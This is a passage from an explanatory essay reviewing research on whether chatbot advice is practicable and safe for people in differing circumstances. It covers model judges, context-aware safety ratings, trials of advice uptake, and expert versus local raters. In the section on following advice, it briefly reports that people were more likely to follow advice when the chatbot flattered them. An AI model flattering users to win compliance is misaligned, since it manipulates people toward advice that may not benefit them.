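| Finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Health | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The judge scored the same text about two points lower after learning that a highly vulnerable person had asked for it, and slightly higher when the person had plenty of resources. At least in finance, the score given without this context was roughly right for a client between these extremes.

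Some of the two-point drop may come from the judge's instructions, which allowed it to subtract a point for users with many constraints and add one for users with few. This rule alone could account for up to half of the drop. Kempermann and colleagues also didn't check the judge against human experts, and they warn that the exact numbers depend on the judge and the prompt. The direction of the change is more believable than its size, since scores fell for all three chatbots on both topics.

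Two of their cases show that safety and practicability can differ. In one, a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommends weighing herself once or twice a week and eating a bit less. This advice is dangerous because she could follow all of it at home for free.

The other case is closer to the tenant's. A delivery driver with two children earns about $18,000 a year, has no savings and owes $3,500 on credit cards. He asks what to do with a small inheritance, and the answer suggests putting it in a high-yield savings account while he decides. The researchers object that savings might earn 4% while his card debt costs more than 20%. Their objection is slightly harsh, because the answer also recommends paying off any debt with an interest rate above about 8%.

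Their other objection is more convincing. The answer discusses Treasury bills, retirement accounts and ladders of fixed-term deposits, but the driver avoids complicated apps. It also recommends that people with variable incomes save 6 to 12 months' expenses for emergencies. If he spends everything he earns, that would be $9,000 to $18,000, which he may never be able to save.

The scoring instructions required the judge to consider whether the user's education and technical skills would affect their ability to carry out the advice, and included "advice requiring resources user clearly lacks" as an example of probable harm. But the judge combined such obstacles with every other source of danger in a single safety score. A 3 could mean that the user can't follow the advice or that they would get hurt if they did, and these problems need opposite corrections.

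### How much people say about themselves

Raters would need fewer profiles if people described their own situations. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts to each question. They compared a judge who saw only the prompt and the answer with one who also saw the full profile. For highly vulnerable users, adding five facts reduced the gap between the two judges' scores from about 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9 in finance, and from about 2.2 points to between 1.3 and 1.4 in health.

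In finance, describing the user's situation may have helped more than the remaining gap between the two judges suggests. Even for the least vulnerable users, the judges still differed by 0.7 to 0.8 points after five facts, so most of that gap may have little to do with vulnerability. In health, five facts clearly weren't enough.

The researchers asked professionals which facts were most relevant to safe advice, and asked 100 chatbot users per theme which ones they would be most likely to mention. Using one ranking instead of the other made no significant difference, although the researchers had also expected the choice of facts to matter. The two groups' top five facts had an average of 4.5 in common in health and 3.75 in finance, so people seem to recognise which facts matter when they see them on a list.

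A chatbot normally gives users an empty text box. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 8 of 15 people seeking health information were unsure how to word their request and what to disclose, and 4 thought it safer to leave out personal details. The students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tended to share sensitive facts if they believed the chatbot needed them. A labourer with no bank account might be willing to say so, but only if it occurred to them that an answer about saving would assume they had one.

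How much context people give also depends on the topic. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) looked at health questions in large collections of real conversations and found that people often gave context about mental health problems, which it describes as an exception. The details people volunteer may also not help much. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) gives the example of a web developer who mentions ten years of experience and asks how to improve. From that, the chatbot can judge what level to aim at, but not whether the developer has the time or money for a course.

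People who have the most to explain about their situation may still write little about it. In the study of financial advice described earlier, people with low financial literacy wrote less about their finances. A chatbot can ask for the missing details. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran four studies with 163 people and found that a chatbot's questions could draw out details that people might not volunteer or know to share. Participants valued being asked even when the questions delayed the answer by several turns.

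### What earlier conversations reveal

People also reveal facts about themselves gradually, over many conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used this to repeat the comparison with real users. In India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 1,252 people donated their ChatGPT histories for payment, and these contained 15,555 conversations about health. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the answers with slightly modified instructions from *Safe for Whom?*. The researchers counted a conversation as high-risk if any answer in it scored 3 or less.

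For the context-aware scores, a model compiled a profile from what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. This was possible for 5,657 conversations from 427 people. The judge rated those conversations riskier than average even without the profiles, so the results don't represent all 15,555 conversations.

With the profiles, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose from 29% to 45% overall, and by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk (roughly 1,030) became high-risk. Between 5.6% and 9.9% of the high-risk ones (roughly 150 in total) became low-risk, typically because the profile showed that a hazard didn't apply to that user. A judge that doesn't know the user's situation therefore underestimates risk much more often than it overestimates it.

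Ratings of fitness advice changed the most, with the high-risk share rising by 26 to 30 points. The judge gave a 6 to advice that a user in India do heavy compound exercises, then a 1 after learning that the user had had surgery on the small intestine. Ratings of conversations about symptoms and medical conditions changed less, probably because the text already made the danger obvious. Context seems to matter most for advice that looks harmless to almost everyone, such as advice to set up an automatic transfer.

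As in the earlier study, the judge could take off a point for users with many constraints. To check whether this rule explained the result, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined three component scores to which it didn't apply. With the profile, the judge rated harm as 0.55 to 0.73 points more likely and 0.32 to 0.39 points more severe, and the answer's safeguards as 0.39 to 0.49 points weaker. The rule therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the judge also had instructions to look for vulnerabilities in the profile, and a long list of illnesses might make it more cautious about any answer. A stronger check would be to give the judge another user's profile and see whether the scores fell just as far.

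### Do people react as strongly as model judges?

Both studies of safety relied on model judges. In the experiment with follow-up answers, model judges responded more strongly to context than people did. In a newer study, *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched 2,257 health questions with anonymised patient records from the US. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question with no record, with a summary of about 270 words, and with the full clinical notes. Clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions, and a model judge rated the answers to all 2,257. Both always had the full record. The table shows their scores for the 95 questions, on a scale from −1 to 1.

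| Quality | Judge | No record | Summary | Full notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | Clinicians | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Helpfulness | Model | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Actionability | Clinicians | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Actionability | Model | 0.26 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The clinicians and the model judge both rated answers higher when the chatbot knew about the patient, but the model's ratings rose much more. For actionability, the summary raised the clinicians' ratings by 0.24 points and the model's by 0.71. The clinicians found no significant difference in safety, though 95 questions may be too few to detect a small one. Human experts would probably find smaller effects than those in the two safety studies.

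However, Sayres and colleagues varied the information given to the chatbot while keeping the raters' information the same. Their results show that context can improve an answer, but not how reading the record would change a clinician's verdict on the same answer.

Actionability here meant that the answer gave clear guidance and next steps that someone could follow, which is not the same as practicability. Clinicians knew which patient each answer was for, yet they gave the answers written without a record 0.61 for actionability and only 0.13 for helpfulness. Answer A would also score well on actionability, because "set up an automatic transfer on payday" is a clear next step.

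In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), raters were even less impressed by personalised answers. Three raters saw facts about a user, taken from that person's real conversations, and compared a generic answer with one that a model had written using those facts. They judged the personalised answer no better in 54.6% of cases. When asked which facts should affect an answer, the raters picked about 20%, while models picked 40% to 60%.

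Model judges again gave higher scores than people did. Some also rewarded answers just for mentioning a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while people showed almost no such preference. This could be a serious weakness in judging practicability. If an answer began "Since you're paid in cash" but then recommended the automatic transfer, such a judge could still prefer it to a better answer that never mentioned cash.

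The raters in this study may have missed facts that mattered, though, since they were strangers to the users and agreed with each other only moderately. Many facts may also really have been irrelevant, because the questions came from a separate dataset. Zhang and colleagues say that ideally the user should judge. Neither of these 2026 studies had people rate the same answers with and without a description of the user's situation, so the 2024 experiment remains the best evidence on whether a description changes the verdict.

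### When the safest advice is out of reach

An answer can become safer without becoming easier to act on. The scoring instructions that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used list "recommending professional consultation" as an example of advice with negligible risk. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found that 56 lacked a referral to a professional or played down how serious the problem was. Adding "see a doctor" would often have raised the score, but where doctors are scarce, that may be the advice the user is least able to follow.

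A context-aware judge could detect this, because the instructions also mentioned money and location. Sayres and colleagues describe a patient who had found physical therapy helpful but stopped because it "got expensive". The chatbot had this information and still recommended physical therapy as a main next step. The model judge flagged the mistake, but the obstacle was almost explicit in the record.

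Descriptions usually state a fact without explaining the obstacle it creates. A rater who learns that the labourer has no bank account may still not know how hard it would be to open one. A longer description could explain that, but whoever writes it has to know which details matter.

Even professionals can disagree about which facts matter for safe advice. Kempermann and colleagues asked ten professionals to rank facts by their relevance to it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their rankings scored 0.84 for managing debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other high-risk habits.

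A description can also lead people and models to consider too few possibilities. When someone asked how to treat red skin, Gemini considered only causes that fitted the conditions in the patient's record, and clinicians flagged the answer as potentially harmful. A rater could make a similar mistake with the labourer by rejecting any answer that involves a bank, even if a local branch would open a free account that afternoon.

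## Do ratings given in advance predict what happens when advice is followed?

Almost all the ratings described so far were foresight ratings, which raters give before anyone knows the results of following the advice. Hindsight ratings come afterwards. Researchers can check how good foresight ratings were by comparing them with the outcomes. In the word game, for example, the advice that players rated highest helped them no more than the rest.

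A bad outcome doesn't always mean that advice was impracticable. Answer A, the automatic transfer, can fail each of the three savers differently: the labourer can't set it up, the salaried worker may never get round to it, and the tenant follows it and ends up worse off. If advice makes no difference to people who don't follow it, then

average benefit = c × w × b,

where c is the share of people who could carry out the advice, w is the share of those people who do, and b is the average benefit to people who follow it. Practicability affects only c. Suppose 65% of askers have a bank account and 60% of those set up the transfer. Then 39% of askers follow the advice, 26% could but don't, and 35% can't. A survey that counts only followers would report the 39% and leave the other two groups mixed together.

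### Research ideas before and after someone carries them out

The most direct comparison of ratings given in advance with ratings given afterwards concerns ideas for experiments. In an earlier study, experts scored ideas from a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, higher than ideas from human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the program's ideas and 19 of the human ones.

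Each researcher chose topics they knew and received a random idea on one of them, without learning who had written it. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the papers and code. The table shows average scores out of 10 before and after the work.

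| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers expected the model's ideas to be 1.17 points more effective than the human ideas, but once the projects were done, the model's ideas scored 0.66 points lower. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four qualities. The final 0.66-point gap is less certain, because a gap of that size could easily arise by chance with only 43 projects. Still, a reward model trained on the first set of scores would have learned to prefer the model's ideas, and the second set does not support that preference.

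The human ideas' average effectiveness score hardly changed, but this doesn't show that reviewers judged individual ideas well. The average would also have stayed the same if they had overrated half the ideas and underrated the other half by the same amount. Si and colleagues found that an idea's scores before and after the work were in most cases only weakly correlated. For excitement about the model's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the ideas rated most exciting beforehand tended to rank among the less exciting afterwards. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 19 or 24 ideas, and disagreement between reviewers would also weaken them. But they give no sign that reviewers could pick out the best ideas in advance.

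The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the projects were carried out, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed. One wrote that an idea for reducing bias would, if the experiments went well, make "a solid paper worthy of acceptance at any conference", while admitting that this was hard to predict. The finished project's average overall score was 4.0. Once they had results, nearly all reviewers considered how well the method had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, and heavy demands on computing power, which reviewers had almost entirely overlooked beforehand. A rater who reads answer A and pictures the money arriving in the savings account is likewise assuming that the advice will work.

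Few of the model's ideas seem to have lost points because they were impracticable. The clearest cases are six ideas that called for people to judge the results. One proposed recruiting native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer had praised in advance as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a model judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. The first reviewer had therefore given credit for a step that was too costly to take. None of the human ideas needed this change, so people seem to have been better at proposing practicable evaluations. But leaving out all six ideas didn't alter the main result. Most of the drop came from methods that researchers carried out but that worked less well than expected, which is a problem with b rather than c.

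The study was also designed to keep c high. The people and the model that supplied the ideas were told to propose something feasible within three months, and Si and colleagues paid for the researchers' time and computing. One researcher found an idea too vague to carry out without inventing much of the method. Si and colleagues ended that project and excluded it, so the idea that may have been the least practicable never received a hindsight rating. Another 22 of the 66 researchers who signed up left for personal reasons. Ignoring these departures makes sense when comparing the quality of ideas, but in ordinary advice, a plan that takes 100 hours is impracticable for someone who doesn't have the time.

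The two groups of reviewers overlapped only partly, but if the later reviews were simply stricter, scores for the human ideas should have fallen as much as scores for the model's ideas. The researchers also did not obviously do a worse job on the model's ideas. They spent less time on them (94 hours on average, compared with 113), but reviewers gave the two sets of projects nearly the same scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. The result may not extend to other topics or newer models, because all the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and newer models may be better at proposing experiments that work.

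### Whether people follow a chatbot's advice

For personal advice, the best evidence comes from a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

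In the groups that discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. If these reports are accurate, at least three quarters of the people who discussed a problem received some advice they could carry out. This suggests that chatbots' advice on everyday problems is often practicable for adults in a rich country.

However, participants could object to a suggestion during the conversation and get a different one, whereas raters compare fixed answers. Someone who acted on only the easiest of several suggestions could also truthfully say they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues warn that people may misremember what they did or want to give a good impression. The 24% who didn't follow the advice may have been unable to, unwilling, or unconvinced by it, and the overall figure doesn't separate these reasons. People who discussed health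 were more likely to follow advice than those who discussed careers (73% versus 65%). Following career advice may depend more on what employers do, or it may take longer than three weeks.

The researchers varied whether the chatbot's instructions emphasised safety, whether they asked for specific, actionable advice, and whether the chatbot received information about the participant, including demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers to questions about their problem. Giving the chatbot this information raised the share of participants who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues think this is probably because the chatbot could fit its advice to the person's situation, making the advice more feasible and useful. That would match the earlier evidence that default answers suit some people much better than others. But the effect is small, and could plausibly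 be anywhere from almost nothing to about eight percentage points. People may also be more willing to follow a chatbot that seems to understand them.

Asking the chatbot for actionable advice slightly increased the amount of advice it gave but had no detectable effect on whether people followed the advice. This fits the earlier finding that clinicians could rate an answer as actionable without finding it very helpful.

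Participants also rated the advice immediately after the conversation, so the researchers could check which ratings predicted what people later did. Stated intention to follow the advice strongly predicted whether people followed it. They were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. Ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not improve the prediction. Concreteness might still matter indirectly, by making people more likely to intend to follow the advice. Outside raters can judge concreteness by reading the answer, but only the person who asked can say whether they intend to follow the advice.

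Effort seems to have mattered surprisingly little. A model judge estimated how consequential the main piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. The researchers combined these estimates into a measure of the stakes, which had no clear relationship with whether people followed the advice. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% said they had followed it. This may be because people had already steered the conversation towards things they could manage.

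Following advice isn't proof of its quality either. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when the chatbot had flattered them. Flattery doesn't give anyone more money or time, so it presumably raised w, the willingness of people who could already follow the advice.

In a newer experiment, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received a summary of a long survey about the person's life and personality, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received neither. After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice than the third group, by roughly 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations.

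Personal information can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the second group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on. It had instructions on how to personalise its answers, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may account for the difference. People in all three groups became more willing to take advice over the week. Willingness rose fastest in the survey group, which had closed about half of its gap by the fifth day.

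Participants could tell that the personalised chatbots were adapting to them, but didn't find these chatbots more useful. Ratings of usefulness rose at about the same rate in every group, so familiarity with the chatbot seems to have mattered more than personalisation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the UK trial, because people in that trial were asked weeks later what they had done, whereas Akbulut and colleagues asked about advice uptake straight after each conversation. The topic may also matter, since knowing someone's hobbies and personality may do little to make relationship advice easier to carry out, while a single fact about a bank account can determine whether the labourer can use answer A.

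### Advice that people follow without benefit

Luettgau and colleagues also measured well-being, using questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, social life and other topics. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the two groups did not differ. Those whose chatbot had personal information were doing slightly better than those whose chatbot had none, but no better than the control group.

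People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was also true in the control group, where following the advice meant doing something about a hobby. Followers in both groups also rated the advice about one point higher out of five when asked whether it had made them feel better. This may be because people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Followers would therefore have rated the advice favourably in hindsight whether or not it had caused their improvement.

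Well-being is a demanding test, since good career advice needn't make anyone happier within three weeks. But *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* reports a similar problem in a trial that gave 1,070 working mothers in Kibera, an informal settlement in Nairobi, time-saving services, cash or neither. The researchers had predicted that the services would do the most for well-being, stress and conflict at home. All three groups improved on these measures by similar amounts, so without the comparison the researchers would have thought their prediction was right.

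The clearest evidence that following a chatbot's advice can do harm comes from small businesses, where the outcome is money, which is easier to measure than well-being. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs in 2023. Half could consult a business adviser built on GPT-4 over WhatsApp, and the other half received links to training guides. On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue and profit. But businesses that had performed below the median did nearly 10% worse with it, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. After the researchers corrected for testing several effects at once, the loss remained statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the gain was less certain (p = 0.09).

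To make the advice practicable, the researchers spent several months on the adviser's instructions and asked Kenyan entrepreneurs how clear, relevant and practical its answers were. The final instructions called for easy-to-implement strategies and ruled out costly or high-tech solutions. So people in roughly the recipients' situation had judged in advance how practical the advice was, and the researchers had used those judgements. Perhaps the advice would have been harder to follow without this work, but the weaker businesses still lost money.

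According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, by the same researchers, weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The adviser gave everyone generic suggestions, such as advertising or lowering prices, along with more specific ones. Weaker businesses tended to act on the generic suggestions, while stronger ones found ideas that suited them. For example, a cybercafe began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

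Cutting prices is about as practicable as business advice can be, since any shopkeeper can charge less tomorrow, but it can be very expensive. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% discount reduces the profit per item from 20 shillings to 10, so the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. In the formula, c is close to 1 and b can be negative.

The trial's data partly support this explanation. When weaker entrepreneurs described recent changes to their businesses, 41% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Among stronger entrepreneurs, 55% of those without the adviser mentioned one or the other, and access lowered the share by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. So without the adviser, stronger businesses were already using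 discounts and advertising at least as much as weaker ones, apparently without harm.

The problem may have been how weaker entrepreneurs used these methods, or their customers and margins, rather than the methods themselves. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, a summary of the research, points out that firms in emerging markets often have fewer resources to absorb mistakes. A failed promotion that a profitable shop could easily absorb might be a serious loss to a struggling one. Otis and colleagues put more weight on entrepreneurs' judgement in selecting and implementing advice, which is plausible, but the trial didn't vary judgement separately from the other differences between strong and weak businesses.

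One milk seller, whose business was below the median, ran into both kinds of failure. After a price rise drove customers away, the adviser suggested selling other dairy products. The suggestion was hard to follow because the seller couldn't find a reliable supplier, and it didn't help much because customers didn't like the new products. When the seller reported that yoghurt hadn't worked, the adviser's next suggestions included making cheese and running workshops on subjects such as making yoghurt at home.

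The owner of a food stall, whose business was above the median, asked for more detail on one suggestion, then objected that unusual dishes would cost more than low-income customers could pay, that loyalty schemes were unfamiliar, and that community events might need a lot of capital. The adviser then suggested cheap local ingredients and paper punch cards. These are only two conversations, but a rater reading the first answer could miss obstacles like the ones the owner listed.

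The trial also shows a problem with rating a whole answer. The adviser usually offered three to five suggestions at a time, and entrepreneurs who used it received an average of about 22 in the weaker group and 27 in the stronger one. As with the savings tips, more suggestions make it more likely that at least one is usable, but they also give the reader more chances to choose a harmful one. A rater can score the list accurately for people who choose sensibly from it and still be wrong about what happens to a reader who immediately chooses the discount.

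### Forecasts of what will work

Researchers also ask people to forecast the results of trials. These forecasts are useful evidence about foresight because trial outcomes are usually more objective than a second rating. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects on a prediction website, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects, but the average forecast was still a fairly good guide to the actual effect. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

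A reward model learns only from differences between scores, so raters' optimism does harm only when it is greater for some answers than for others. The reviewers of research ideas rated the model's ideas much too highly, but their ratings of the human ideas' effectiveness were about right on average. This difference changed which group of ideas looked better.

A preference rating mostly has to get the order of two answers right. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis tested a similar ability in 863 experts, mainly economists and doctoral students, who predicted the results of seven large trials. Across 161 pairs of policies, an individual expert's predictions put the more effective policy first 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Averaging the predictions of ten experts raised this to about 82%, and averaging those of 30 raised it to 86%.

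One trial in Sweden compared two ways of encouraging people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. A payment of about $24 raised vaccination by just over 4 percentage points, while information about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness raised it by 0.7 points, which could have been chance. Only 55% of individual experts predicted that the payment would work better, but groups of ten got it right 95% of the time.

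Averaging helps here because the experts' individual errors partly cancel out, leaving their average belief. Otis points out that if that belief is wrong, larger groups become more reliably wrong. Preference datasets typically have only a few ratings for each pair of answers, so their accuracy on questions like these might be closer to an individual expert's than to that of a group of 30.

Averaging also worked well in another early test. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how much effort people would put into a tedious task, pressing two keys over and over, under 15 different incentives and messages. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. DellaVigna and Pope note that someone who wants advice will usually have the opinion of only one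 expert or a few.

Accuracy also depends on what people are comparing. In Otis's study, individual experts' predictions were little better than chance for ways to encourage mask wearing in the US, but quite accurate for a Kenyan trial that compared cash with psychotherapy. The difference between the two treatments in that trial was large. Haushofer reports in *The Comparative Impact of Cash Transfers and a Psychotherapy Program* that a year later, people who had received cash had higher consumption, more assets and better psychological well-being than the control group, while the therapy had no measurable effect.

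Forecasts seem to be less useful when there are many similar options. Megastudies are a good test of this. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines them as massive field experiments that test many treatments at the same time on a common outcome. In one, more than 61,000 members of a US gym chain received one of over 50 programmes meant to get them to exercise more. Small rewards for returning after a missed workout raised weekly visits by up to 27%, according to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021), who ran the study, reported that impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would be most effective.

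Knowing the recipients' circumstances might help people predict results more than general expertise does. In *Graduate Student Nicholas Otis Interviewed by Chazel Hakim*, Otis describes a project in Kenya that gave people a few dollars along with different messages, such as that the money was for people on low incomes or that they could use it to help their community. The researchers asked people similar to the recipients which message would work best. Predictions from 25 of them were closer to the true effects than the results of a pilot experiment with just over 100 participants. Asking 25 people is also much cheaper than running a pilot, but a pilot that small is quite noisy, so the predictions didn't have to be very accurate to beat it.

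People's judgements about what will benefit them may be less informative. *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* describes another Kenyan trial, in which researchers asked people on low incomes how much cash they would consider as good as a particular programme, such as farming advice, farm supplies or a gift of poultry. They then randomly gave each person either the programme or cash equal to its cost. People who received the option they had valued more did no better than the others on consumption, food security, assets, psychological well-being or sense of autonomy. The results were precise enough to rule out any meaningful difference.

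In the UK trial, by contrast, people's intentions were a good guide to whether they later followed the advice. People may be better at predicting what they will do than how much it will help them. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle this, but it would make sense, because the labourer knows there is no bank account to transfer money from and may not know whether a savings group would leave the family better off in a year.

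Most of these forecasts were also about programmes that an organisation delivers. Recipients of a cash transfer don't have to do much, so c is close to 1 and forecasters mainly have to predict b. Advice leaves all the work to the reader, and even an accurate forecast of its average effect could fail to show that some readers can't follow it. Suppose forecasters correctly predict that recommending an automatic transfer will raise savings by an average of $100 a person. That average would be the same whether everyone could follow the advice and saved an extra $100, or only one person in five could and saved an extra $500.

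## Which raters and which questions would give better judgements?

It takes time to find out what happened to people who followed advice, and developers often need ratings sooner. They could get better ratings by choosing different raters or asking raters different questions.

In December 2024, Google reportedly stopped letting some contractors skip prompts outside their expertise. The contractors evaluated Gemini's answers for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which follows a TechCrunch report, the old guidelines told them to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* quotes the new rule: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were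 to review the parts they understood, so someone with no scientific background could end up rating an answer about cardiology.

Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* summarises a 2025 Guardian article in which a Google rater described pressure to work faster on topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that raters' feedback helps it measure its systems but doesn't directly affect its models. Even so, bad ratings could mislead Google about which version of a model gives better answers. These reports concern only Google and don't show how common such rules are elsewhere.

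Letting raters skip questions might not help much with the savings question. A contractor knows whether they are a cardiologist, but nearly everyone has some experience of saving money, so a rater who has always had a bank account may not realise that they lack the knowledge to judge answers to the labourer's question.

### Doctors and agronomists

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known attempt to have experts define good advice. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria for judging the answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points, and a model judge decides which criteria an answer meets. Two of HealthBench's seven themes are close to practicability. One covers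 whether the model seeks missing context. The other, global health, includes whether an answer suits local resources.

The physicians also checked some answers themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, each a simple yes or no on whether an answer met a criterion. Two physicians usually judged the same case, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. Physicians said yes 77% of the time, and two people saying yes at random that often would disagree in about 35% of cases. So the physicians agreed more often than they would have by chance, but not by a huge margin. They disagreed most, in 30% of cases, on criteria about seeking context.

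Physicians had separately agreed on labels for the kind of uncertainty some of the prompts involved. Raters disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. This suggests that doctors find it harder to agree on how to answer someone they know too little about than on how to handle an open medical question. But the labels accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has other causes.

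Hiring stricter or more specialised doctors would probably not fix this. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians disagreed less when they worked within their specialty. That test was weak, though, because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases the physician received.

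Experts' criteria may also not suit where the asker lives. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) found that nearly 17% of HealthBench's scenarios and 60% of its criteria needed adapting or didn't fit the Japanese health system. Even with a panel from 60 countries, the physician who writes the criteria for one conversation may know little about the asker's country. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a language model wrote most of the conversations, so there was often no real asker to consult.

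Experts rating agricultural advice can miss obstacles that they know exist. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), agronomists in Kenya and India scored several models' answers on five qualities, including actionability. They rated all the models very highly and found no significant differences between them, which gave developers little help in choosing one. Yet the same project concluded that the right answer often depends on what the farmer grew before, how much fertiliser is already on the field, and which supplies the farmer can find and afford. The scores can't have reflected these facts if the questions didn't state them.

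*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes four reviewers, mostly based in Bihar, India, with five to ten years of experience in farming advice. They agreed on more than 90% of recommendations about doses and application rates, but less often on timing or the choice between organic and chemical methods. The project treated much of this disagreement as legitimate and kept both answers when each was valid. The same approach would keep both A and B on the savings question.

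The project's idea of useful advice still doesn't account for whether people can afford to follow it. Singh and colleagues contrast "apply fertilizer appropriately" with an instruction to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare, 21 and 45 days after transplanting rice. The second version is much better for a farmer who can buy urea, but the exact dose doesn't help one who can't afford it. Expert reviewers of research ideas similarly overlooked computing costs.

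### People in similar surroundings

Samiksha, an evaluation project in India, relied on people closer to the users. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) first interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health. Fifteen paid workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, drawing on their own lives and concerns. Twenty-three native speakers rated three models' answers and compared them in pairs, with "Not sure" as an option.

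The interviews show what people close to the users can contribute. The researchers used the interviews to write example questions for the workers. In one, the asker wants to know how to change gynaecologists without awkwardness, because the current one tells the asker's mother everything. "Talk to your doctor" is safe and generally sensible advice, but it won't work here, and a distant rater could understand why from the question. Someone who knows the setting might also see which alternatives would get back to the mother.

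However, the raters scored clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, with no separate score for whether the asker could follow the advice. The organisations had said that a good answer should begin by asking for missing details, but the final criteria left this out because the evaluation covered only single answers.

People can live in the same country without sharing the same situation. The fifteen people who wrote the questions were aged 19 to 36, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. They may know much more about Indian clinics than a rater in California does, but a graduate in Bengaluru may never have had to save without a bank account. They also found accuracy hard to judge, and were more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. Local raters can therefore complement doctors but not replace them.

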